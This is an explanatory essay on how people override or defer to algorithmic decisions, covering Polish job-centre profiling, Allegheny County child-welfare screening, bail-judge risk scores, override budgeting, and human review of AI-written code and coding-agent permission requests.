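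*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the University of Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, examines how Polish job centres used the profiling system. Researchers later obtained the system's scoring rules and interviewed people who had designed it.

### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Before 2014, Polish law gave priority for training, internships and subsidised jobs to broad groups, such as the young and the long-term unemployed. These groups came to include about 90% of the unemployed, but fewer than 13% received any such help in 2011, so job centre staff had a wide choice of whom to help. Critics said that staff favoured skilled people who would have found work anyway, a practice called creaming, and that their choices varied from town to town. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* recounts that supporters of the 2014 reform presented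 an algorithm as the solution.

The new questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, including the person's age, sex, education and time out of work. A clerk, called a client counsellor, asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked standard answers. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, with higher scores for people who seemed harder to place in a job. The software added the points into two totals, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

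The profile determined which help a person could apply for. The shares in the table come from Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*.

| Profile | "Employment potential" | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2% | Job placement and some grants, such as for starting a business; other services in justified cases |
| II | Average | 65% | The full range, if the job centre had the money |
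| III | Lowest | 33% | Optional programmes and outsourced services, which few job centres offered |

Nobody could appeal against a profile. The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the answer list, because it expected people to give false answers to get more help.

Ministry officials chose the questions and points in discussions with managers and counsellors from eight job centres, rather than basing the points on a statistical estimate of who would find work. A statistician then adjusted the formula so that it would put 20% of the unemployed in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

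Bovens and Zouridis were therefore right that discretion had moved to the system's designers. But most of it went to senior civil servants, whom Bovens and Zouridis had expected to lose power to programmers and statisticians.

### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to a letter the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska do not give the exact period the figure covers, but it is at most about the system's first year. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also puts the early share at just under one in 100. Later research gives the share only as below 4%, so changes may have become more common after 2015.

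According to the ministry, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so the 0.58% of profiles that were changed were not all changed by a few people. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If each counsellor profiled that many people once, they made an average of 1.4 changes each, or about three for each counsellor who ever made one.

Lack of time is the most obvious reason. In December 2014, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Some took place in open-plan offices, where an unemployed person might not want to mention an illness or a debt.

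A counsellor who changed a profile also had to type a justification. The software recorded every change and displayed a warning, highlighted in green, to remind her of this. A justification that took five minutes would roughly double the time she spent on that person. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ministry had set a high *c*, the cost of overruling, for every disagreement, while agreeing with the profile carried none.

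The ministry's handbook may also have discouraged changes. It told counsellors they could change the profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and his answers. This presents the override as a way to catch dishonest applicants, and gives little encouragement to a counsellor who thought the formula had misjudged an honest one.

Trust in the tool explains less of the counsellors' deference to it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted to change the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and traced this partly to policy and to how job centres organised the work. Still, GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019)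 reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker. Some may have trusted it, and others may have found it easier to let it decide.

Clerks probably also left profiles unchanged because they agreed with them. Staff in the job centres that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska studied believed that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance, as did the job centre representatives who helped design the questionnaire. One counsellor called the third profile "a big plus" because she no longer had to look after those people and had more time for the ones she could help. She had no reason to move anyone out of it, whether or not the formula had classified them correctly.

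*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on counsellors into four kinds: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence shows that several of these influenced counsellors in the same direction, but not how much of the 0.58% each explains.

### Discretion in the questions and answers

The counsellors had already made many decisions by the time the profile appeared. One question asked what the unemployed person was ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included commuting more than an hour and a half each way, taking a job below their qualifications and working without a contract. The person could not see this list, so they might say only that they were sending out applications. A counsellor who had time could explain the question and suggest possibilities, and one experienced counsellor said that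 she had to steer the conversation at this point. Another counsellor might tick a single answer and move on, so the same person could get different scores from different counsellors.

Some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer. For example, if an unemployed person had turned down several job offers, a counsellor might conclude that the person lacked motivation. Others had to interpret conditional answers, such as a woman's willingness to move abroad if the pay was good enough, because the form had no option for them.

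A question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Counsellors described three ways of dealing with a homeless person:

- One ticked "too much competition" if she thought the problem was only the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the person was dirty.
- Another asked further questions until she found a listed obstacle that also applied, such as poor health.
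- The third approach was to make sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

Staff also chose among the people the formula had made eligible. Job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. One manager told his staff to use the exception for profile I and give training to motivated people who were likely to find work, which he called "picking raisins". The algorithm was supposed to stop this kind of selection, known as creaming.

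### What the low override rate shows

The official rate of 0.58% is a minimum because it counts only the departures that the software recorded. This is the first reason not to conclude from it that the counsellors had lost their authority to the software. A counsellor who wanted to move somebody from profile III to profile II could change the profile and write a justification, which would appear in the log, or she could tick a more favourable answer before the software calculated anything. The second way was faster and safer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found counsellors working around the algorithm without openly correcting it, much as some of the German loan consultants changed a customer's length of residence. GISWatch adds that some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

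However, counsellors could affect a result without controlling it. The counsellor who ticked "too much competition" for a homeless man changed his score, but she may not have known by how much, or which profile would follow. The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. With 15 or 20 seconds for each question, many ticks were probably guesses, so the results depended heavily on who did the interview even though the interviewer had not really decided them. Only counsellors who aimed for a particular profile, like those who sent homeless people to profile III, clearly had real authority over the result.

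The ministry could have tested whether counsellors only influenced the profiles or controlled them. It could have played the same recorded interviews to many counsellors, asked each which profile she thought was right, and then had her fill in the form. If different counsellors' forms gave the same person different profiles, the result would depend on the counsellor. If a counsellor's forms also produced the profile she thought was right more often than other counsellors' forms did, she would be controlling the result.

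How much authority clerks kept also depended on the decision. If funding had stayed at its 2011 level, about 13 in every 100 unemployed people would have received a place on a programme. Even if all of those places went to the 67 people in profiles I and II, staff would have picked roughly one eligible person in five. Staff had mostly lost that choice for the 33 people in profile III, who could not apply for the regular programmes. Counsellors in one job centre saw people in profile III as rarely as twice a year, compared with up to once a week for profile II.

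The claim that the tool was accurate cannot justify how rarely counsellors overrode it. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. Its data on the unemployed were unreliable, and its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. There was no measured error rate to compare with the 0.58% override rate, so it is impossible to say how many profiles a good counsellor should have changed.

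### How the system ended

For its 2015 report on the system, Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights organisation, used statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for published criteria and a right of appeal. After the court ruling, it obtained the questions and scoring rules from the ministry and published them. The Supreme Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Women scored differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

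The decisive case began in December 2016, when Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the provisions behind the system. The main objection was that parliament had let the minister decide in a regulation which personal data the job centres would use, although the constitution requires an act of parliament for this. In 2018 the Tribunal, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, unanimously upheld this objection and discontinued the rest of the case.

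Parliament could have met this objection by copying the list of data into the act, and counsellors could then have kept accepting nearly every profile after a five-minute interview. The government instead chose to abolish profiling, which ended in 2019. The ruling protected the unemployed from a ministry that collected their data without proper legal authority, but it did not decide how much influence a counsellor must have on the outcome.

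### What Danish caseworkers asked for

The ministry consulted staff from a few Polish job centres about the questionnaire, but mostly to help it divide up scarce places. Flügge and colleagues began by asking caseworkers which decisions they wanted help with. In October 2019 they held a workshop with 35 to 40 Danish social workers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The participants discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old with two children, arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on four decisions about him.

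| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to start him gently on an internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move him to a less demanding one for health reasons | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Most participants wanted the tool to give advice, and hardly any wanted it to automate a task other than requesting medical records, which seemed routine. When the researchers later interviewed caseworkers in job centres, they found that this task also needs judgement. Some clients take a request for their records as a sign of distrust, so a caseworker may wait until she knows them better. Flügge and colleagues therefore treat the votes with caution. The participants were also judging a tool they had to imagine.

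The caseworkers mainly wanted the tool to strengthen their position. Job centres pay for medical assessments and managers must approve the cost, so an algorithm's recommendation could help a caseworker get one approved. It could also help her persuade a client that an internship had worked for people like him. But a manager who gives weight to the recommendation when it agrees with the caseworker will probably also do so when it doesn't, and she will then need a better argument than before.

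One caseworker imagined software that would warn him that a client had failed to complete any of nine internships, but he did not want the job centre to archive the advice, because he was still the specialist. The Polish system instead recorded every disagreement between caseworkers and the software. Without a record, managers can't hold a disagreement against a caseworker, but nobody can check later whether the caseworker or the software was right more often. A job centre could keep the record and forbid managers to use it in appraisals, much as LogisticsCorp's works council stopped managers from using sensor data to monitor individuals.

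Several participants worried about what they would lose by relying on the software. One compared it to satellite navigation, which leaves people unable to find their way without it. Another expected caseworkers to consult their colleagues less if software gave the advice. Petersen and colleagues, who studied Danish child protection services, found that social workers exercise discretion largely through such consultation. In 2018 the Danish government had agreed to write new laws with fewer subjective criteria, which would be easier for software to apply, partly because it regarded discretion as arbitrary. A caseworker who discusses a difficult family with two colleagues is less arbitrary than the government assumed, but also slower. Caseworkers in the Danish job centres were already short of time, and some at the workshop feared that they would accept the software's suggestions too easily.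 They were each responsible for up to 50 people, while the average Polish counsellor had 234.

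## Overriding a risk score: child-welfare screeners and bail judges

Two groups of American officials depart from their risk scores far more often than the Polish counsellors, who changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, closed about a third of the calls that their tool had marked for investigation. Bail judges in a large east-coast city went against 18% of the recommendations they received. In both places, researchers found a way to assess whether the overrides were good decisions.

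### What a screener sees

When someone calls the Allegheny County hotline to report that a child may be neglected or abused, a call screener decides whether the county will investigate. If she "screens in" the call, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. The law requires an investigation for some calls, such as those about bodily injury or sexual abuse. For the rest, the screener decides from the caller's account, which may be vague, and the county's records on the children and adults involved. Those records contain hundreds of items, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history and behavioural health.

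In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns the records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that any child on the call receives from either model.

If any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still close the call, but only with a supervisor's approval. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the county raised *c*, the cost of overruling, only for overrides that close a high-scoring call.

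### A fault that produced wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county learned that database queries were wrongly returning zero for parts of a family's history, so the model was scoring incomplete records. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The county disclosed the problem, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each screener saw with the correct score on 11,802 calls where the screener had a choice.

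The screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, probably because staffing limits how many the county can investigate, but they chose different calls. They investigated 71% of families whose correct removal score was 18 or more, up from 58% before the launch. Investigations also became somewhat more productive, since the share that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%.

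Child-welfare screeners investigated only 66% of the calls that the screen labelled mandatory and closed the rest with a supervisor's approval. When the label was a mistake because the correct score was below 18, they investigated 57%.

The difference was larger for families that the faulty score underrated. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

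This is strong evidence that the screeners had real authority. If they had simply followed the score, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated. The underrated families were twice as likely to be investigated, so the screeners must have been using other information. They could open the county's records, which still held the history missing from the model's inputs. The tool also influenced them, since its launch changed whom they investigated. Unlike the doctors in the heart-sound study, who gave up correct answers for an AI's wrong ones, the screeners were making real decisions about children.

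It is unclear from the numbers whether anyone noticed the fault. A screener who reads a long history of reports will worry about the child whatever the score is, and may never ask why it is low. The benchmark, which is the model's corrected score, can also be wrong about a child. The social workers' decisions to open a case are a partial check on it, but the social workers may have relied on the same records.

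Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated overrated families less often than correctly rated ones only in the highest band, and even there they investigated more than half of the calls that the screen had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. The data do not show how often supervisors refused an override, so screeners may have wanted to close more than 34% of the calls labelled mandatory.

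De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still see the original records, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff hired later might depend on the tool more, which is also the worry about the newcomers at the German bank.

### Who gets investigated

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, reported that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points if the score alone had decided, compared with 9 for screeners using the tool. The county then told them that they had used the wrong dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of their paper, reran everything on the data the county recommended.

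| Share of children investigated (corrected data) | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held up, but the table supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The hypothetical rule would have investigated every child in the tool's high-risk group. That group was 58% of all children, well above the share that screeners chose to investigate, and nobody had proposed using the score that way. The gap in the screeners' own decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced. Screeners kept the score from widening the gap, which is valuable, but the wider gap they prevented had never existed in the county's decisions.

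The rerun also reversed the accuracy comparison between the score and the screeners. In the original analysis, the score alone was more accurate, 51.0% to 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. On the corrected data, the screeners were more accurate, 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because screeners said they were not trying to predict the same things as the tool.

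According to a 2022 post on the blog of GroupLens, a research group, one child-welfare screener checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The model's inputs include criminal history. The old sentence may well help predict whether the county will eventually remove a child, even if it is weak evidence of whether the child is in danger this week.

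A later study is more favorable to the tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, found that introducing the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. A journal accepted the study in May 2026. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, but they still describe it as an aid to screeners, who make the decision.

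A randomised trial at another American child welfare agency comes closer to testing whether human judgement improves the decision. In *Better Together?* (2025), teams choosing which families to investigate could consult a similar 20-point score, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital records showed that children fared better when the teams had access to the tool. Access also reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. An earlier draft reported that teams with the tool investigated fewer of the high-scoring families and more of the low-scoring ones than teams without it, so the improvement did not come from complying with the score. Perhaps the summary of a family's past left the teams more time to discuss the current allegation. The trial had no group that followed the score strictly, so it cannot show whether that would have worked better or worse.

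### The missing half of the evidence on bail

A bail judge decides whether a defendant is released or stays in jail until the case ends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report recommended detention for the defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and release for the rest, sometimes with regular check-ins. It also listed facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any concerns the pretrial officer had noted. Judges usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less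 than five minutes.

The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, without approval. Of every 100 defendants, they released about nine whom the algorithm would have detained and detained about ten whom it would have released. Those counted as detained include people who could not pay the bail the judge had set.

Bail judges' overrides are easier to assess than screeners' because the law in this city gives judges one goal. They should release most defendants while avoiding misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. But when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct, so the files don't show how well the algorithm's recommendation would have worked. Banks likewise don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid their loans.

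Comparing raw misconduct rates would also mislead. A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will have fewer failures than a lenient one, even if she is no better at telling people apart. Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems in four steps:

1. Judges work rotating shifts, so chance largely determines who hears a given defendant. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people.
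2. The researchers took all defendants up to a certain risk score and noted what share of them each judge released, and how many of those misbehaved. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group. A line through the judges' results, extended to a release rate of 100%, estimates how the whole group would have behaved if nobody had been jailed.
3. They repeated this for different cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate for each share of defendants it might release.
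4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with the 80% who have the lowest scores.

Write *M* for a judge's misconduct rate among the people she released, and *M*\* for the algorithm's at the same release rate. The effect of her overrides is then

$$\Delta = M - M^*$$

A positive Δ means the judge would have done better to let the scores decide whom to release. A judge who departs from the recommendations only to release more people, and otherwise follows the scores, has a Δ of zero, so leniency alone does not count against her.

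### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% more misconduct. Among 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 missed court or were arrested again. The algorithm recommended releasing about 840, of whom an estimated 116 would have done so.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this estimate is much less certain (standard error 14 points). The 90% and 10% estimates are the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

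If the court had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people the judges did release. That implies a rate of about 9% among the people they jailed, so the judges seem to have detained safer defendants than they released. The 9% is sensitive to error in the 14.7% estimate, and would rise to about 15% if that estimate were one point higher. Even so, there is little sign that the judges had identified the dangerous defendants.

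The judges might have had a different goal, such as preventing violence, and tolerated missed court dates. The researchers tested this by counting only new arrests, then only violent ones, and then weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society. With these weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. New arrests are an imperfect measure because they depend partly on where the police patrol.

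Roughly a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, and the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. Evidence from other courts is less encouraging. Lee and colleagues cite a study in Kentucky in which judges overrode the recommended bail more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The news outlet Hell Gate reported that New York City judges departed from their own tool more often for Black and Hispanic people.

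### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and the defendants they chose to treat differently were similar too. Experience, political party, sex, race and a law degree made no detectable difference. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The two groups differed in how they used the facts that the algorithm left out. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate each group's decisions, using only the information the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the additional facts helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so their reading of those facts made their decisions less accurate. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the pretrial officer's warnings.

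The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that after these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few shifts. The better judges' release rate did not fall in this way.

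In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when they set bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay. The better judges more often set conditions such as drug treatment, and the weaker judges more often required money bail.

Results for single judges are noisy, so the researchers put a judge in the "better" group if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. That group probably includes some judges who did worse. The ranking reflects more than luck, however. A judge whose early cases put her one point behind the algorithm was on average 0.69 points behind in her later ones.

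Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2025) compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that the recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant offends. The same incentive would discourage judges from releasing a defendant against the recommendation, since they would lack that protection.

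### Two standards for a good override

The screeners look good and the judges look bad, but the researchers were not measuring the same thing.

| | Screeners in Allegheny County | Bail judges |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to investigate a family | Whether to release a defendant |
| Cost of an override | A supervisor's approval to close a call labelled mandatory | None set by the court |
| Overrides | 34% of mandatory labels | 54% of detention and 12% of release recommendations |
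| A good override | Departs from a wrong score, towards the corrected one | Lowers misconduct without lowering the release rate |
| Finding | More overrides when the score was wrong | Worse results than the algorithm for 90% of judges |

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people resist a faulty tool, and Angelova and colleagues tested whether people improve on a working one. A person who forms her own view from the file will tend to resist the faulty tool but may not improve on the working one, because she departs from correct scores as well as wrong ones. If a fault had corrupted the bail scores, some of the weaker judges might have limited the damage. Most of the calls labelled mandatory were labelled correctly, and the screeners closed a third of all calls with that label. It is not known whether those closures were mistakes.

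Neither test is easy to apply elsewhere. The bail test requires a single legal goal and outcomes that everyone accepts as a measure of it, whereas a screener has to weigh a child's immediate safety, the burden on the family and the county's limited staff. The Allegheny test requires an error in the scores that someone later corrects.

### Should overrides be rationed?

If most people override badly, an organisation could limit how many overrides each of them gets. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how a sensible caseworker would use a limited number of overrides. They assume that overrides are already scarce in practice, because managers object to too many and places in housing or hospital run out, and they do not recommend imposing a limit.

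In their model, a caseworker has *k* overrides left and τ decisions to go. *V* is the total benefit she can expect from there on. She should override only if the gain in the present case is at least

$$V(\tau-1,\,k) - V(\tau-1,\,k-1)$$

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it. With two cases left and one override, this equals the average gain she can expect from an override in the last case.

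Suppose an override gains nothing half the time and between 10 and 14 otherwise, for an average of 6 over all cases. The decision-maker should then take any gain available now. Now suppose an override gains nothing in half of cases, 2 in 45% and 100 in the other 5%. The average is 5.9, so she should pass up a gain of 2 and wait for a larger one. Multiplying every gain by a thousand would change neither decision. How often she overrides depends on whether the gains are similar or include rare, very large ones.

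Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers had no formula, so the researchers used a decision tree to reconstruct their usual rule and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers were less likely to send households that would normally go to transitional housing to an emergency shelter when people had recently left transitional housing. Overrides were also more common on Mondays. Both patterns fit the model, but the researchers note that staffing and the mix of cases could produce the Monday effect.

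The model assumes that the caseworker correctly sees what each override would gain and never makes things worse. Under those assumptions, a limit on overrides can only do harm, because it prevents some useful changes. The argument for a limit has to rest on evidence like that from the bail judges, many of whom could not tell a good override from a bad one.

A limit would probably help with those judges. Each heard about 600 cases in the period and overrode about 110. If a judge's overrides are no better than random, cutting them in half should remove about half of the damage, whichever ones she gives up. But the limit would also bind the best judges, who override just as often and whose overrides are worth keeping. It would also change how many people go to jail. A judge who has used up her allowance must detain everyone with the highest score, including some of the nine in 100 whom judges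 now release against the recommendation. A limit only on overrides that keep people in jail would avoid this, and the estimate for releasing everyone casts the most doubt on those overrides.

A limit on overrides looks dangerous for the screeners. They needed many more overrides when the database fault appeared, and an allowance set in normal months would have run out. Child protection also resembles the example with rare gains of 100, since a single override may prevent a death. A screener who rations sensibly would save her allowance for such a case and let many unnecessary investigations go ahead. If the limit also covered calls with low scores, she might have to close one that frightened her, and screeners investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores.

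Allegheny requires a screener to get a supervisor's approval each time she closes a call labelled mandatory, but does not limit how often she can do so. A court could do something similar by asking for a written reason whenever a judge detains a person whom the algorithm would release. It would be hard for a court to give better judges more freedom, because Angelova and colleagues found that about 600 cases are generally too few to measure one judge's skill reliably.

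## Software engineers approving code written by AI

Many software companies ask for a second person's approval on almost every change to their code, whereas Allegheny County asks for one only on some closed calls. In code review, a programmer submits an edit as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, asks questions, and either approves it or sends it back. After approval, the programmer merges the change into the program. If it causes trouble later, somebody can revert it, usually with another pull request that undoes the first.

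The reviewer has formal authority because the code change waits for her approval. But review also normally relies on the author having worked through every line and being able to explain it. AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands to carry out a task, make this less likely. A programmer describes what he wants to the agent and may submit the resulting code after barely reading it.

Suppose an author understands 95% of the changes he writes, and a reviewer independently understands half of them. That leaves one change in 40 that neither of them understands. If an AI agent writes the changes and the author understands only half of them, that share rises to one in four, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

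*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing AI-written pull requests. Most said they trusted these less at first than human-written ones, and they paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. But they reported checking the code in largely the same ways.

### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

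Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. The main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it compares developers with colleagues in the same month and so excludes whatever raised everyone's output.

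The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read, and they were typically longer.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half were approved without such a comment. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

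| Human review of the change | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval may come from someone who read the code and had nothing to add, and half of all changes already got one before the target. Still, nearly all the extra work per reviewer ended in silent approval. Automated review filled much of the gap in human review, as the share of changes that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

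AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds.

Careful review also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all changes fell back sooner because more of them skipped careful review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

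He and colleagues say their estimates of the gain in output are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average, because the company was keen on AI, did not cap spending on the tools, had many new code repositories and had announced its target publicly. A company with a smaller gain would presumably put less pressure on its reviewers, though one that couldn't afford automated review might cope worse with the same pressure.

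Public software projects show a similar decline in human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the AI-generated requests got no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. When people took part, they were often instructing an agent rather than judging the code themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes that a person had made with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Some public projects have a single maintainer with no colleague to ask, so these figures are weaker evidence about companies.

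### What a flat revert rate can mean

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly at He and colleagues' company. This measure is more informative than the merge rate, since a company that lets more faulty code through should have to undo more of it. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat. They give it little weight because a lenient reviewer or an automatic approval lets bad changes merge as easily as good ones.

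Review may still work, with AI reviewers catching what people used to catch and people saving their comments for the changes that need them. He and colleagues found some support for this. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also more likely, by about the same margin, to open a new feature there. The extra work was therefore not disproportionately repairs.

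Alternatively, the failures may surface later or elsewhere. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to work with slows later changes without anybody reverting it. A team in a hurry may also patch a fault instead of reverting the change that caused it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they cannot tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

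Rapid growth in the number of changes also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. Tripling in a little over a year means growth of about 9% a month. If faults took six months to find, each month's reverts would apply to changes from six months earlier, when there were about 40% fewer. A true revert rate of 5% would then appear as 3%.

Both readings assume that human review was preventing reverts. If automated tests were already catching most of the faults that lead to reverts, the company could have dropped human review and seen no change in the revert rate.

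To tell which reading is right, the company would need to trace each fault, outage and security problem back to the change that caused it, record how that change was reviewed, and do this for a year or more. Even then the comparison could mislead, because people probably look hardest at the riskiest changes. The company could avoid this by having experienced reviewers with plenty of time check a random sample of the changes due for automatic approval. The faults they found would show what the missing human reviews would have caught.

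### Approving what the agent does

Code review happens after the work is finished, but an agent may also ask permission to run a command or change a file while it is working. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). These requests matter separately from code review because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

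Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier figure of 93%. Like a low override rate, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are routine.

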